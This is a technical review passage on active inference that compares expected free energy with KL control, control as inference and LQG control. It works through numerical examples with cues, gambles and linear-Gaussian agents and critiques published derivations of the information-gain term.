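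Because a fixed plan cannot respond to the cue, "cue, then right arm" has the same expected log preference as "centre, then right arm". The information term still leads the agent to the cue, where it can replan using what it observes. If the cue shows that the reward is on the right, the right arm gets probability 0.52 on the next move, the left arm 0.08 and the other two locations 0.20 each. Recursive planning accounts for the benefit of responding to the cue, because it scores each action on the assumption that the agent will respond well to later observations.

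### The price of information

The two terms of the score are in the same unit, so the agent trades one against the other at a fixed rate. Suppose a hidden state has two equally likely values, and the agent may consult one of two cues, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Suppose also that the agent has no preference between the two readings of a cue. Its uncertainty before looking is ln 2 = 0.693 *nats*, the unit of information for natural logarithms. This falls on average to 0.325 after the better cue and 0.673 after the worse one.

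| Cue | Risk | Ambiguity | Minus expected log preference | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 0 | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.325 |
| Right 60% of the time | 0 | 0.673 | 0.693 | 0.020 | 0.673 |

Both forms give the same scores, and the better cue scores 0.348 nats lower. Now suppose that the better cue comes with a loud noise that the agent disprefers. It keeps the lower score until the noise reduces the log preference by 0.348 nats, which makes the outcome with the noise e^0.348 = 1.42 times less probable under the preference prior than the outcome without it.

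Dividing by the inverse temperature β converts this into units of reward. If ln C is βr plus a constant, the agent gives up to 0.348/β units of reward for the better cue, or about 0.35 units at β = 1, 3.5 at β = 0.1 and 0.035 at β = 10. The standard score has no separate parameter for curiosity, so a designer who rescales the rewards, perhaps only to make the agent's choices less random, also changes how much reward it will give up to learn something. Da Costa and colleagues describe another parameter, which multiplies the whole expected free energy inside the softmax and so changes the randomness without changing this trade-off.

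The weight the agent gives to information does not depend on what the information is for. If the agent later has to guess the hidden value for a prize of R, the better cue raises its chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9, so the cue is worth 0.3R. If it never has to guess, the cue is worth nothing. The information term is 0.368 nats in both cases, and would be the same for a fact that has no bearing on any goal.

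When the agent samples its plans, 0.348 nats is a point of indifference rather than a strict limit. With no penalty on either cue, the softmax picks the better one only 59% of the time. If the better cue carries a penalty of 0.348 nats, the agent is equally likely to pick either, and at higher penalties it still sometimes picks the better cue.

### Preferences over states or over observations

A designer can also place the preferences on hidden states. The usual score is then

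G_S(α) = KL(q(s | α) ‖ C(s)) + Σ q(s | α) H(p(o | s)).

The ambiguity term is unchanged, but the risk term now compares predicted states with preferred states. Both conventions are in use. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) defines preferences over observations, *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) defines them over states, and *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) defines them over both.

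Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, tried to derive these two scores, the information-gain form and a fourth form from a single definition. The fourth is the expected value of −ln C(o, s) minus the entropy of the predicted states, and it favours plans that keep many states within reach. Their key assumption is that preferred states produce preferred observations through the agent's own likelihood, so that C(o) = Σ p(o | s) C(s). Under that assumption,

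G_S(α) = G(α) + Σ q(o | α) KL(q(s | o, α) ‖ C(s | o)),

where C(s | o) is the result of applying Bayes' rule to the preferred states. The added term is never negative, so G is at most G_S. The information-gain form equals G, and the entropy form equals G_S. Kenny arrives at the same inequality. All four forms agree when each observation identifies the state with certainty, as in an MDP.

Otherwise the added term can change the agent's behaviour, as in the example with the two cues. Suppose the agent prefers both hidden values equally, so it also prefers both readings of each cue equally. Suppose too that it learns the hidden value before it chooses a cue.

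| Agent's belief | Cue | Score with preferences on observations | Score with preferences on states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values equally likely | 90% | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Both values equally likely | 60% | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Certain of the value | 90% | 0.693 | 1.018 |
| Certain of the value | 60% | 0.693 | 1.366 |

The informed agent has nothing left to learn from either cue. It is indifferent between them if its preferences are over observations, but if its preferences are over states, it still favours the better cue by 0.348 nats. This is because ambiguity measures how noisy a cue is, and knowing the answer doesn't make a cue less noisy. When preferences are over observations, the risk term cancels the better cue's advantage in ambiguity. The informed agent can predict that cue's reading more confidently, so its prediction is further from the even split it prefers.

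Minimising G_S does not necessarily minimise G, although Champion and colleagues write that it will because G_S is an upper bound. The cues provide a counterexample. If the better cue is made less preferred by 0.1 nats, the informed agent chooses the worse cue when it minimises G and the better one when it minimises G_S. Elsewhere in the paper, they leave it as an open empirical question whether the two scores lead to different behaviour.

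In their synthesis, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues replace risk over states with risk over observations by assuming that the added term is close to zero. The same example is evidence against this step. For the informed agent, the term is 0.325 for one cue and 0.673 for the other, so it accounts for the entire difference between them.

Champion and colleagues also show that some preferences over observations match no preferences over states. For example, suppose there are two states and a sensor that is right 60% of the time, and the agent prefers to see the first reading with probability 0.8. Solving for the preferred states gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1. Even an agent that was always in the first state would see the first reading only 60% of the time, so only preferences between 0.4 and 0.6 are compatible with preferences over states. The agent can still plan with the observation score,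 which is well defined as long as the preferences give every observation a nonzero probability. But the observation score is no longer linked to the state score, and a designer who specifies both kinds of preference may specify two that contradict each other.

Some earlier papers used the same symbol for the preferences and the model's predictions, which is equally risky because the agent has one distribution for what it forecasts and another for what it is meant to bring about. Champion and colleagues prove that if the two share both the likelihood p(o | s) and the posterior p(s | o), the preferred distribution over states must equal the prior one, so the agent has no goals beyond what it already expected. "Goals as prior beliefs" is therefore a loose description of most discrete agents, whose preference prior is separate from the generative model.

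Defining expected free energy with preferences over observations recovers all four forms, but Champion and colleagues found no first-principles justification for that definition. Defining it with preferences over states recovers only two of the forms, but is justified by the idea that the agent should reach its preferred distribution over states. Champion and colleagues consider preferences over states safer when a design needs both kinds, but these are hard to write down if a neural network has learned the states and nobody can tell which are good.

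### Acting by reflex

The older continuous-time agents act to reduce prediction errors, without scoring plans. Their generative model describes how position, velocity, acceleration and higher derivatives evolve, and which sensations they cause, with Gaussian noise throughout. *Active Vision in Binocular Depth Estimation* uses a model of this kind. With Gaussian noise, variational free energy is largely a sum of squared prediction errors, each weighted by its precision (the inverse of the variance). If the model predicts an elbow angle of 90 degrees and the joint sensors measure 70, the 20-degree error drives the muscles until it disappears, which Kenny describes as a motor reflex. The agent does not compute information gain, so it will consult a cue before moving only if its model already predicts that it will.

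## When do active inference and KL control give the same policy?

If an agent always knows its state, the ambiguity term drops out of its score. The observation identifies the state with certainty, and the expected free energy of one future step reduces to the risk:

G(α) = KL(q(s | α) ‖ C(s)).

KL control ends in a divergence too. Its expected cost is KL(u ‖ u*) − ln Z, where u* is proportional to the passive probability times e^(−c). Suppose that both agents look one step ahead and can choose the next-state probabilities freely. The active inference agent does best by choosing C, which brings its risk to zero, and the KL controller does best by choosing u*. They behave identically exactly when

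C(s) = p(s) e^(−c(s)) / Z.

Designers usually build the preference prior from the costs alone, as C(s) ∝ e^(−c(s)). The condition then holds only if the passive dynamics p are uniform. If they aren't, the designer has to multiply the preference prior by the passive dynamics to meet the condition, so the agent prefers a state partly because it is likely under those dynamics.

In the earlier example with three next states, the costs were 2, 1 and 0 and the passive probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A preference prior built from the costs alone assigns the states probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which the active inference agent adopts. The KL controller chooses 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Under the KL control objective, the active inference agent's total cost is 1.02, only slightly above the optimum of 0.97 and well below the 1.30 for no control. The gap widens when the lowest-cost state is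 unlikely under the passive dynamics. With passive probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, the KL controller would go to the third state 4% of the time. The active inference agent would still go there 67% of the time, because its score does not depend on the passive probabilities.

### Agents that choose plans

Most active inference agents choose among plans and cannot set probabilities freely. For them, the passive dynamics can also enter through the plan prior E, which represents habits. If every action has one certain outcome, each plan produces one trajectory, and its expected free energy is the cost of that trajectory plus a constant. The probability of a plan is then

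q(α) ∝ E(α) e^(−c(α)).

This is the KL controller's optimal distribution if the plan prior E gives each plan the passive probability of its trajectory. With a uniform E, an agent that samples its plan reaches the three states with probabilities 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, as before. With an E of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it reaches them with probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The match holds for plans of any length. An agent with the passive dynamics p in both E and its preferences would count them twice, so the designer should include them in only one.

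Active inference and KL control can give different policies when outcomes are random. Suppose that one action leads for certain to a state that costs 0.5, and another leads with equal probability to a state that costs 0 or a state that costs 1. Both actions have an expected cost of 0.5. A KL controller of the general form, whose KL penalty applies only to departures from its reference policy, is indifferent between them if that reference is uniform. The active inference agent prefers the second action, because risk is expected cost minus the entropy of the predicted state, up to a constant. That entropy is ln 2 = 0.69 for the second action and zero for the first, so the agent chooses the second with probability 2/3. The two methods would agree only if every action had an equally unpredictable outcome.

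Over several steps, active inference and KL control differ in another way, even when the agent can choose transitions freely. Active inference compares the predicted distribution at each time with the preferred one, while KL control compares distributions over whole trajectories. Suppose two states are equally good, the passive dynamics are uniform, and the agent tosses a coin once, goes to the state the toss selects and stays there. Seen from the start, the agent is equally likely to be in either state at every later time, so the risk is zero throughout. Under KL control, each step of staying put adds a penalty of ln 2, because the passive dynamics would have moved the agent half the time. An active inference agent that replans follows the same policy as the KL controller. After the toss it knows which state it is in, so staying put now carries a risk of ln 2 per step, and it tosses the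 coin again.

Millidge and colleagues write that active inference on MDPs is equivalent to KL control, but leave the details to future work. The equivalence holds only if the passive dynamics are uniform or already built into the agent's priors, and the transitions are either freely chosen by the agent or deterministic.

### Goals as a prior or as a likelihood

When the state is hidden, the comparison depends on where in the model the designer puts the goals. Millidge and colleagues trace the differences between active inference and control as inference to this choice. In their account, an active inference agent has a prior over observations that is biased towards rewarding ones, so it expects to observe what it wants. In control as inference, the model of the world stays accurate and the goals go into a separate likelihood, the probability that the optimality variable equals one. If the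 log preference ln C(o) serves as the reward, the scores of a plan for one future step are

active inference: −E[ln C(o)] − information gain,

control as inference: −E[ln C(o)] + ambiguity.

Millidge and colleagues conclude that active inference has an information-gain term that control as inference lacks, and that control as inference is sensitive to an ambiguity term absent from active inference. The second claim is misleading. Information gain is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity, so the active inference score also contains the ambiguity. The two scores differ only in the entropy of the predicted observations, which active inference subtracts and control as inference leaves out.

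The two cues from the previous section, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, show the effect of this entropy. While the hidden value is unknown, both kinds of agent favour the more reliable cue by 0.348 nats. Once they know the value, the active inference agent is indifferent between the cues, but the control-as-inference agent still favours the more reliable one by 0.348 nats. The control-as-inference agent therefore avoids noisy sensors even when it has nothing left to learn, as does an active inference agent whose preferences are over states.

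Even this ambiguity term depends on a choice in the derivation. The model includes the future observation, but the agent's belief q covers only states and actions. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) shows that if the belief also includes the observation, the added entropy exactly cancels the observation term in expected free energy. The same algebra applies to control as inference. An agent that treats a future observation as one more unknown therefore has no reason to avoid ambiguity, unless the designer adds one separately.

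Millidge and colleagues also argue that active inference loses a degree of freedom, because a prior over observations that encodes the goals can't also serve as a forecast, whereas control as inference keeps the two separate. They connect this to a view of perception in which an organism has optimistic expectations about what it will encounter and acts to fulfil them. Most discrete agents avoid this loss because their preference prior is separate from the generative model, so they can forecast an outcome they don't want.

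A variant of active inference called "likelihood-AIF" isolates the effect by putting the bias in the likelihood p(o | s) instead of the prior. The information gain then disappears, leaving the expected log of the biased likelihood, a divergence of the predicted states from the model's transitions, and a divergence of the policy from its prior. If the log of the biased likelihood is set equal to the reward, this is exactly the objective of control as inference for an MDP, although the variant is meant for a POMDP. Because the observation now encodes the reward, the model no longer describes what the agent senses.

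Imohiosen and colleagues unify the two approaches differently. They place the cost on the same quantities that the agent observes, and change the observation model at the present moment. Observations up to then are real measurements with the sensor's noise, while later ones are set to the desired values. The later ones have Gaussian noise whose precision is proportional to the weight in the quadratic cost. One pass of Bayesian inference then estimates past states and chooses future actions. In a linear example, their agent moved at random for 50 steps while it estimated the state, then switched to control and reproduced the standard optimal controller. Their version of active inference minimises variational free energy, with the desired observations used as data, and has no information-gain term. The unification therefore covers the part of active inference that was already closest to control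 as inference.

### From inference to planning, one entropy at a time

A more systematic comparison starts from the observation that "inference" can mean several things. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, show that the common kinds all maximise the same expression over a distribution q of states and actions,

Σ E[ ln p(s′ | s, a) + β r ] + entropy,

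and differ only in which entropy they add. (The sum runs over time steps, and a term for the first state is omitted here.) Ordinary *marginal* inference, which computes the full posterior, adds the entropy of all the states and actions together. Inference of the single most probable trajectory adds none. Marginal MAP inference looks for the best fixed sequence of actions while averaging over the states, and subtracts the entropy of the action sequence from the total.

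None of these finds the best policy when outcomes are random. For a given policy π, the log of the expected exponentiated reward is the maximum over q of

E[ Σ { ln p(s′ | s, a) + β r + ln π(a | s) } − ln q ].

The policy appears in only one term, which is largest when π(a | s) equals q(a | s). That term then cancels the part of ln q that describes the actions, so planning corresponds to the entropy of the next state given the current state and action, without the entropy of the actions. The resulting problem is concave, so any local optimum is global, and for an ordinary MDP it has the same solution as value iteration. Marginal MAP inference, which finds a plan rather than a policy, is NP-hard in general.

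Nuijten and colleagues bring active inference into this scheme by writing the goals into the generative model as preference priors and taking the model's variational free energy as the baseline. Because they minimise where Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues maximise, they add the planning correction as a penalty on the entropy of the actions. Each row of their table adds its own terms to those of the rows above. The last column here gives the result when the belief keeps the model's own transition and observation probabilities, the prior over actions is uniform and the preferences are over states.

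| Objective | Entropy terms added at each step | Quantity minimised, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference (KL control) | None | Expected cost minus the entropy of the actions |
| Cross-entropy planning | Plus the entropy of the action given the previous state | Expected cost |
| Risk-minimising planning | Minus the entropy of the new state given the previous state and the action | Risk |
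| Full active inference | Plus twice the entropy of the observation given the state and the parameters, minus its entropy given the state alone | Risk plus ambiguity minus novelty |

The first row is KL control, with the action prior and the transition probabilities together forming the passive dynamics. The agent chooses its actions partly at random. Unless its beliefs are constrained to follow the model's transition probabilities, it also treats the outcomes it prefers as more likely than they are under the model. Levine had to add this constraint by hand to stop the agent from relying on luck.

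The correction in the second row removes the reward for random actions. Nuijten and colleagues say that it makes the agent maximise expected reward, and describe it as a penalty on plans that need luck. This holds only if the belief keeps the model's transition probabilities. If the belief is free, as in the theorem of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, the correction gives the policy with the highest expected *exponentiated* reward, which still favours gambles. In the earlier choice between a certain cost of 0.5 and an even chance of 0 or 1, the gamble is equivalent to a certain cost of 0.38 at β = 1, so the agent always takes it. Its belief then gives the good outcome a probability of 0.73 rather than 0.5.

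At β = 0.1 the gamble has an effective cost of 0.488, and in the limit of small β the advantage disappears. The problem then becomes the linear program that operations researchers use to maximise expected reward in MDPs. Without the planning correction, as in plain marginal inference, a small β makes the rewards negligible compared with the entropy of the actions, so the agent follows its prior. The correction removes that entropy, so the best action remains best however small β becomes.

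The third row subtracts the entropy of the new state, the same bonus for unpredictable outcomes that made the active inference agent prefer the gamble. If transitions are deterministic, the bonus is zero and the row is the same as the one above. For a single step, the result is the usual risk. Over several steps it differs, because it averages the risk of each transition over the states the agent might be leaving, while the standard score compares only the overall distribution at each time. A plan like "toss a coin once, then stay" can therefore have zero risk under the standard score but not under the third row.

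In the last row, the observation entropies combine into ambiguity and novelty. The entropy given state and parameters appears twice. One copy is the ambiguity. Subtracting the entropy given the state alone from the other copy gives the negative of the novelty, which is the information the agent expects to gain about its parameters. If the agent already knows the parameters, the novelty is zero, and the row becomes the previous section's score with preferences over states, with the risk again taken transition by transition. Nuijten and colleagues derive the extra terms in the last two rows from additional priors in the model. In their grid worlds, the full objective did at least as well as every version that left terms out.

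Temperature changes the preference prior, which is part of the generative model, whereas the entropy terms change what the agent minimises given that model. Changing the temperature in the first row cannot produce the novelty bonus in the last row.

Definitions of active inference also differ. An earlier version of the table, in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* by two of the same researchers (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025), lists active inference without the planning correction. It defines active inference as the baseline minus the entropy of the new state plus the ambiguity. The difference matters most in the simplest world, where states are visible, parameters are known and transitions are deterministic. Both the entropy and the ambiguity are then zero, so active inference under the 2025 definition is exactly KL control. The 2026 definition keeps the planning correction,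 so in the same world active inference is ordinary reward maximisation, which agrees with KL control only when the temperature is low. The standard agent that samples its plans from a softmax is closer to the 2025 definition, since its actions stay random.

### Linear systems with Gaussian noise

One large class of partially observed problems, *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) control, has an exact solution. In this class, the state depends linearly on the previous state and the action, the observation depends linearly on the state, all noise is Gaussian, and the cost is quadratic. A Kalman filter, which applies Bayes' rule to this class, tracks the mean and covariance of the state. The controller then multiplies the estimated mean by a fixed matrix to get the action, just as it would if that mean were the true state. Engineers can design the filter and controller separately because the best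 action depends on the estimated mean but not on the covariance.

van de Laar, Özçelikkale and Wymeersch (2021), in *Application of the Free Energy Principle to Estimation and Control*, asked when active inference gives the same actions. Their agent has a goal prior proportional to e^(−β × cost) and minimises the variational free energy of all past and future variables at once. It then takes the most probable current action. In the terms of the table above, this is marginal inference. They prove that it matches optimal control under either of two sets of conditions. The first set holds if the model is deterministic and the agent treats its state estimate as exact. The second requires β to approach zero in such a way that the agent's beliefs about the future approach the model's predictions faster than β shrinks. They admit that it is hard to say which problems satisfy the second set, but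 they show that LQG does.

Away from these limits, the agent acts too weakly. In the one-step problem from the section on KL control, which starts at x = 2 and has noise of variance 1, the optimal action is −1. The formula of van de Laar and colleagues gives

a = −2 / (2 + β),

which is −0.67 at β = 1, −0.95 at β = 0.1 and −0.995 at β = 0.01. They describe the controller as more conservative, because it takes the noise into account. The posterior gives a less flattering explanation. At β = 1 the agent expects to finish at 0.67, although its action alone would leave it at 1.33. It counts on the noise to push it the rest of the way. The apparent caution is the same optimism that leads an agent to gamble, and it raises the expected cost from 1.50 to 1.61.

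Their simulation shows the same pattern in two dimensions. The agent started far from the target and planned ten steps ahead. With β = 1, it used smaller controls than the LQG controller and accumulated a higher cost. With β = 0.01, the two were nearly indistinguishable. The agent with β = 1 ended with a lower free energy than the one with β = 0.1, which van de Laar and colleagues interpret as a sign that it modelled the system better. But these two agents have different goal priors, so their free energies are not directly comparable.

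The older agents that act by reflex also differ from LQG in how they estimate the state. Baltieri and Buckley (2020), in *On Kalman-Bucy filters, linear quadratic control and active inference*, point out that the Kalman filter needs a copy of every motor command to account for the changes in the state that the controller caused. The reflex agent, whose model contains no actions, has no such copy. Its estimate is also biased towards the dynamics the designer wants. This bias would be a fault in an LQG controller, but it produces the reflex agent's movement. Baltieri and Buckley consider this design an advantage when unknown outside forces act on the body, since the agent can respond to a prediction error without identifying its cause.

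### Does information gain depend on the action?

Neither the reflex agent nor the agent of van de Laar and colleagues uses expected free energy. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, examined linear-Gaussian agents that do. If the predicted covariance of the state is Σ, the observation matrix is A and the covariance of the sensor noise is R, the information gain is

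½ ln det(A Σ Aᵀ + R) − ½ ln det R.

The information gain does not depend on the predicted mean. An additive control, such as a push, changes the mean but not the covariance Σ, so every push of the same precision gives the same information. A test with four control signals confirmed this. Increasing the mean displacement from 1 to 10 in each dimension did not change the information gain, but changing the variance of the control did. An agent of this kind gains nothing by exploring, even though its score contains a term for exploration.

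The ambiguity is constant too, since it depends only on R. The expected free energy is therefore the risk plus a constant. Koudahl and colleagues use "KL control" to mean minimising this risk, which is the divergence of predicted from preferred observations. This objective contains no passive dynamics and no penalty for effort, so it matches the KL control of Todorov and Kappen only if the agent's priors supply both.

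With suitable priors, the agent that minimises expected free energy matches LQG control exactly. When the covariances are fixed, the risk is half the squared distance between the predicted and preferred means, weighted by the preferred precision, plus a constant. A Gaussian prior over plans adds a quadratic penalty on effort. In the one-step problem, the most probable plan is then a = −1 at every β, whereas the agent that minimises variational free energy reaches −1 only in the limit. The expected-free-energy agent averages over the noise its model predicts, so it cannot be optimistic about that noise.

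Koudahl and colleagues go further and say that such agents show no epistemic drive "under any circumstances", even with *multiplicative* controls, where the action selects the matrix that multiplies the state. These controls change Σ, and hence the information gain. Koudahl and colleagues accept that an agent maximising only information gain would then explore, but argue that in the full score the entropy of the observations cancels, leaving only the constant ambiguity.

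An agent can still explore when ambiguity is constant. In a maze with a perfectly reliable cue, ambiguity is zero everywhere, yet the agent visits the cue because the risk term includes the negative entropy of the predicted observations. The same can happen in a linear system. Suppose the state has mean 0 and variance 1, process and sensor noise each have variance 1, and the agent chooses whether to multiply the state by 1 or by 3. The information gain is 0.55 nats for the first action and 1.20 for the second. If the agent prefers observations near zero with a variance of 100, the second action has the lower expected free energy by 0.61 nats, almost entirely because it gains more information. If the preferred variance is 1, the first action has a much lower expected free energy. The claim that constant ambiguity rules out exploration is therefore too strong for multiplicative controls, at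 least when preferences are vague.

However, the information is of doubtful use. The agent learns more from the sensor only because multiplying by 3 first increases its uncertainty, and it ends up less certain than under the other action, with a variance of 0.91 rather than 0.67.

The agent has a more useful reason to explore when the quality of its sensor depends on the state, as when a robot can read a sign only from nearby. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) keeps the linear dynamics and additive controls but sets the noise variance to 1 + x². From x = 0, with the same variances as above, staying put gives 0.55 nats of information, and moving to x = 2, where the noise variance is 5, gives 0.17. Staying also leaves the agent with less remaining variance, so here the larger information gain does mean better knowledge.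 With a one-dimensional observation, the information gain depends on the action whenever the agent can reach states with different noise. With several dimensions there are exceptions, in which one sensor improves just enough to offset another getting worse, so the total information stays the same.

Corva connects this to a much older result in control theory. A controller of an uncertain system may have to both steer the system and probe it to learn more about it, which control theorists call *dual control*. In LQG problems the controller has no reason to probe, because no action changes how well it will know the state. Equivalently, a linear-Gaussian agent's information gain is constant, so active inference is right not to explore on these problems. When actions do affect later certainty, an optimal controller may also have reason to probe, but unlike the active inference agent, it does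 so only where the knowledge lowers its expected cost.

Corva's theorem applies to the approximate filter usually used in this literature, which evaluates the noise at the predicted mean and treats the posterior as Gaussian. When the noise depends on the state, the true posterior is not Gaussian, and it is not yet known whether its covariance depends on the action in the same way.

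## Does minimising free energy require minimising expected free energy?

An active inference agent will accept less preferred outcomes to gain information, even when it cannot use that information. The usual defence is that any agent that minimises free energy now must choose its plans by expected free energy. The reflex agent and the agent of van de Laar and colleagues cast doubt on this claim, because both minimise variational free energy without computing an expected free energy.

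### The usual argument and its gap

In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge and colleagues reconstruct the defence as a reductio ad absurdum. According to the free energy principle, everything that can change in an organism, including its beliefs about which plan it will follow, changes to lower its free energy. If an agent's prior over plans did not favour low free energy, the agent would choose plans that raise its free energy later, which contradicts the assumption that it minimises free energy. The only consistent prior is therefore that it will follow plans with low free energy. Because the agent has not yet seen the future observations, it must average over them, which is supposed to give the expected free energy.

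The gap is in the last step, because more than one formula fits the description "free energy, averaged over future observations". Millidge and colleagues set two requirements, both of which variational free energy meets. The formula should be a divergence of the agent's posterior belief from its model, and it should be an upper bound on surprise. Let C(o, s) be a *goal model*, a joint distribution over observations and states that includes the agent's preferences. Their candidate, the *free energy of the future* (FEF), and the expected free energy G are then

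FEF(α) = E[ ln q(s | o, α) − ln C(o, s) ],

G(α) = E[ ln q(s | α) − ln C(o, s) ].

Both expectations run over the states and observations that the agent predicts under plan α. The formulas differ only in the first term. The free energy of the future uses the belief the agent will hold after the observation, as variational free energy does, and the expected free energy uses the prediction it made beforehand. Subtracting one from the other gives

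FEF(α) − G(α) = E[ ln q(s | o, α) − ln q(s | α) ] = information gain.

The expected free energy is therefore the free energy of the future minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the drive to explore comes from how researchers defined the expected free energy and does not follow from variational inference.

They also argue that the free energy of the future penalises information gain. Writing the goal model as a biased likelihood C(o | s) times the predicted distribution over states turns this free energy into −E[ln C(o | s)] plus the information gain, which is the complexity term of ordinary free energy. An agent that minimised this score would pursue good outcomes while learning as little as possible.

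### The penalty depends on the goal model

The subtraction is correct, but the penalty is less general than it looks. Millidge and colleagues factor the goal model differently for the expected free energy, as the preferred distribution over observations times the agent's own posterior over states. The comparison would change if both scores used the same goal model.

Suppose a hidden state has two equally likely values. The agent can look at either a blank wall or a perfectly reliable cue with two possible readings. Its preferences are uniform over the three possible observations in the first two rows below, and uniform over the two states in the last row.

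| Goal model | FEF, cue | FEF, wall | G, cue | G, wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred observations, with the agent's posterior over states | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Preferred observations, with the agent's prediction of states | 1.79 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Preferred states, with the true likelihood | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, G for the cue is lower than FEF by 0.69 nats, the information the cue provides. An agent that minimises FEF avoids the cue in the last two rows but is indifferent to it in the first, which uses the standard goal model for preferences over observations. With exact inference, FEF in that row equals the expected surprise −E[ln C(o)], so the agent maximises expected reward. This result appears in an appendix to the paper and is in tension with the main text's claim that agents minimising FEF avoid information.

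Their main conclusion still holds, because an agent that minimises FEF has no reason to look at the cue under any of the three goal models. The table also shows how much the expected free energy depends on its own goal model. In the last row, where the score is risk over states plus ambiguity, the agent prefers a reliable cue to an unreliable one but is indifferent between a reliable cue and a blank wall.

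The two scores also differ as bounds. FEF is never below the expected surprise, so an agent that gets it low enough must also make its preferred observations likely. With exact inference, G is below the expected surprise by the information gain (for the cue in the first row, G is 0.41 and the expected surprise is 1.10). The agent can therefore lower G by learning, without making its preferred observations more likely. If its posterior is approximate, the approximation error raises G, and G is an upper bound on the expected surprise when that error exceeds the information gain. Millidge and colleagues expect this to be rare, because inference reduces the error while the agent seeks information.

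One could reply that the gap closes eventually, because an agent that has learned everything has no information left to gain. Millidge and colleagues accept this argument as a heuristic, but the same argument would justify many other exploration bonuses equally well. They suspect that a full solution would need a model of several connected time steps and of learning itself, so that the agent could account for how information gained now leads to reward later.

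### Derivations that assume away the information

Other attempts to derive the expected free energy from expected surprise have a problem at the same step. One such attempt applies Jensen's inequality with the prediction q(s | α) in place of the posterior. This gives the right expression inside the average, but the average treats the state and the observation as independent draws. Replacing these with joint draws requires assuming either that observations don't depend on states, which makes hidden states pointless, or that the posterior equals the prior, which means the agent has inferred nothing.

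Kenny finds a similar defect in the standard derivation of the information-gain form. The derivation assumes, as approximations, that an observation leaves the belief about the state unchanged and that the goal model equals the agent's posterior times the preferred distribution over observations. Together, these approximations make states and observations independent, so the information gain the derivation is meant to produce is zero.

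Without the approximations, Kenny obtains the risk over states plus the entropy of the predicted observations. This sum is the free energy of the future for the last row of the table. Kenny prefers to drop the entropy term and minimise the divergence of the agent's predictions from its model. The standard updates of variational inference never increase such a divergence, but this guarantee does not extend to expected free energy under any of its definitions.

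### The free energy of the expected future

Millidge and colleagues propose a third score, the *free energy of the expected future* (FEEF). It is the divergence of everything the agent predicts from everything it wants:

FEEF(α) = KL(q(o, s | α) ‖ C(o, s)).

When an actual observation replaces the predicted ones, the free energy of the expected future (FEEF) becomes ordinary variational free energy, provided that the agent's preferences don't bias its model of the present. The same objective can then serve for both perception and planning, which is not true of the expected free energy, G. "Whence the Expected Free Energy?" suggests that one could therefore argue that the free energy principle requires minimising the FEEF instead of G.

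They also split it into two terms,

FEEF(α) = Σ q(s | α) KL(p(o | s) ‖ C(o)) − information gain,

and infer that agents using it will explore exactly as they would with the expected free energy. That does not follow, because the first term can cancel the second. With exact posteriors and the standard goal model, the sum is just KL(q(o | α) ‖ C(o)), the risk over observations. FEEF is then the expected free energy without the ambiguity, and is what Koudahl and colleagues called "KL control".

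The two cues from earlier sections, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, show the difference. When the agent doesn't know the hidden value and likes both readings equally, FEEF is zero for both cues, so the agent is indifferent between them, whereas minimising expected free energy leads it to choose the better one. If the agent already knows the value, FEEF is 0.368 for the better cue and 0.020 for the worse one, so it chooses the worse cue, whose readings are closer to an even split. Millidge and colleagues note that FEEF has no ambiguity term and describe this as a further reason to explore, since it draws the agent to states where observations are hard to predict. Observations are also hard to predict when a sensor is broken, so the agent can be drawn to those states too.

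Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, combined FEEF with neural networks on simulated control tasks. On a mountain-car task that gave reward only at the goal, their agent performed optimally after a single trial. One comparison agent had no information term and another sought out uncertain transitions, and on average neither explored well enough to succeed. In a catching task where random movement was enough to find the reward, all three did about equally well. The agents could see the true state, so they could gain information only about the parameters of the transition model. Tschantz and colleagues did not test expected free energy as an alternative. Their experiments support adding an information term when rewards are rare, but provide little evidence about which objective the term should come from.

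### Epistemic priors

A different reply to the objection keeps variational free energy as it is and changes the model. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, multiply the generative model by preferences over states, C(s), and by three further factors, which they call *epistemic priors*:

on plans: ∝ exp( H[q(s | α)] ),

on states: ∝ exp( −E H[q(o | s, θ)] ),

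on observations and states together: ∝ exp( KL(q(θ | o, s) ‖ q(θ | s)) ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and s and o for whole sequences of future states and observations. Free energy contains minus the logarithm of each factor, so each adds one term. The prior on plans favours plans that leave the future state uncertain. It subtracts the entropy of the predicted states, which turns expected cost into risk. The prior on states favours those with predictable observations, and adds the ambiguity. The joint prior favours observations that would change the agent's beliefs about its parameters, and subtracts the novelty. The total is

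F = Σ q(α) G(α) + KL(q ‖ p) + constant,

where p is the generative model without goals or epistemic priors, and G is the risk over states plus ambiguity minus novelty. If the agent's beliefs about each plan's outcomes follow the model, the minimum is the familiar rule q(α) ∝ p(α) e^(−G(α)).

This inserts the information drive into the model rather than deriving it. Nuijten and colleagues say openly that they constructed the priors to make the free energy split this way. The same method can make an agent minimise any function h(α), such as the number of right turns in a plan, by giving each plan a prior proportional to e^(−h(α)). The construction therefore shows that planning by expected free energy can be a case of free energy minimisation, but not that a free energy minimiser must plan this way. In Nuijten and colleagues' T-maze, agents without the epistemic priors never visited the cue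 in 200 episodes, while the agent with them always did.

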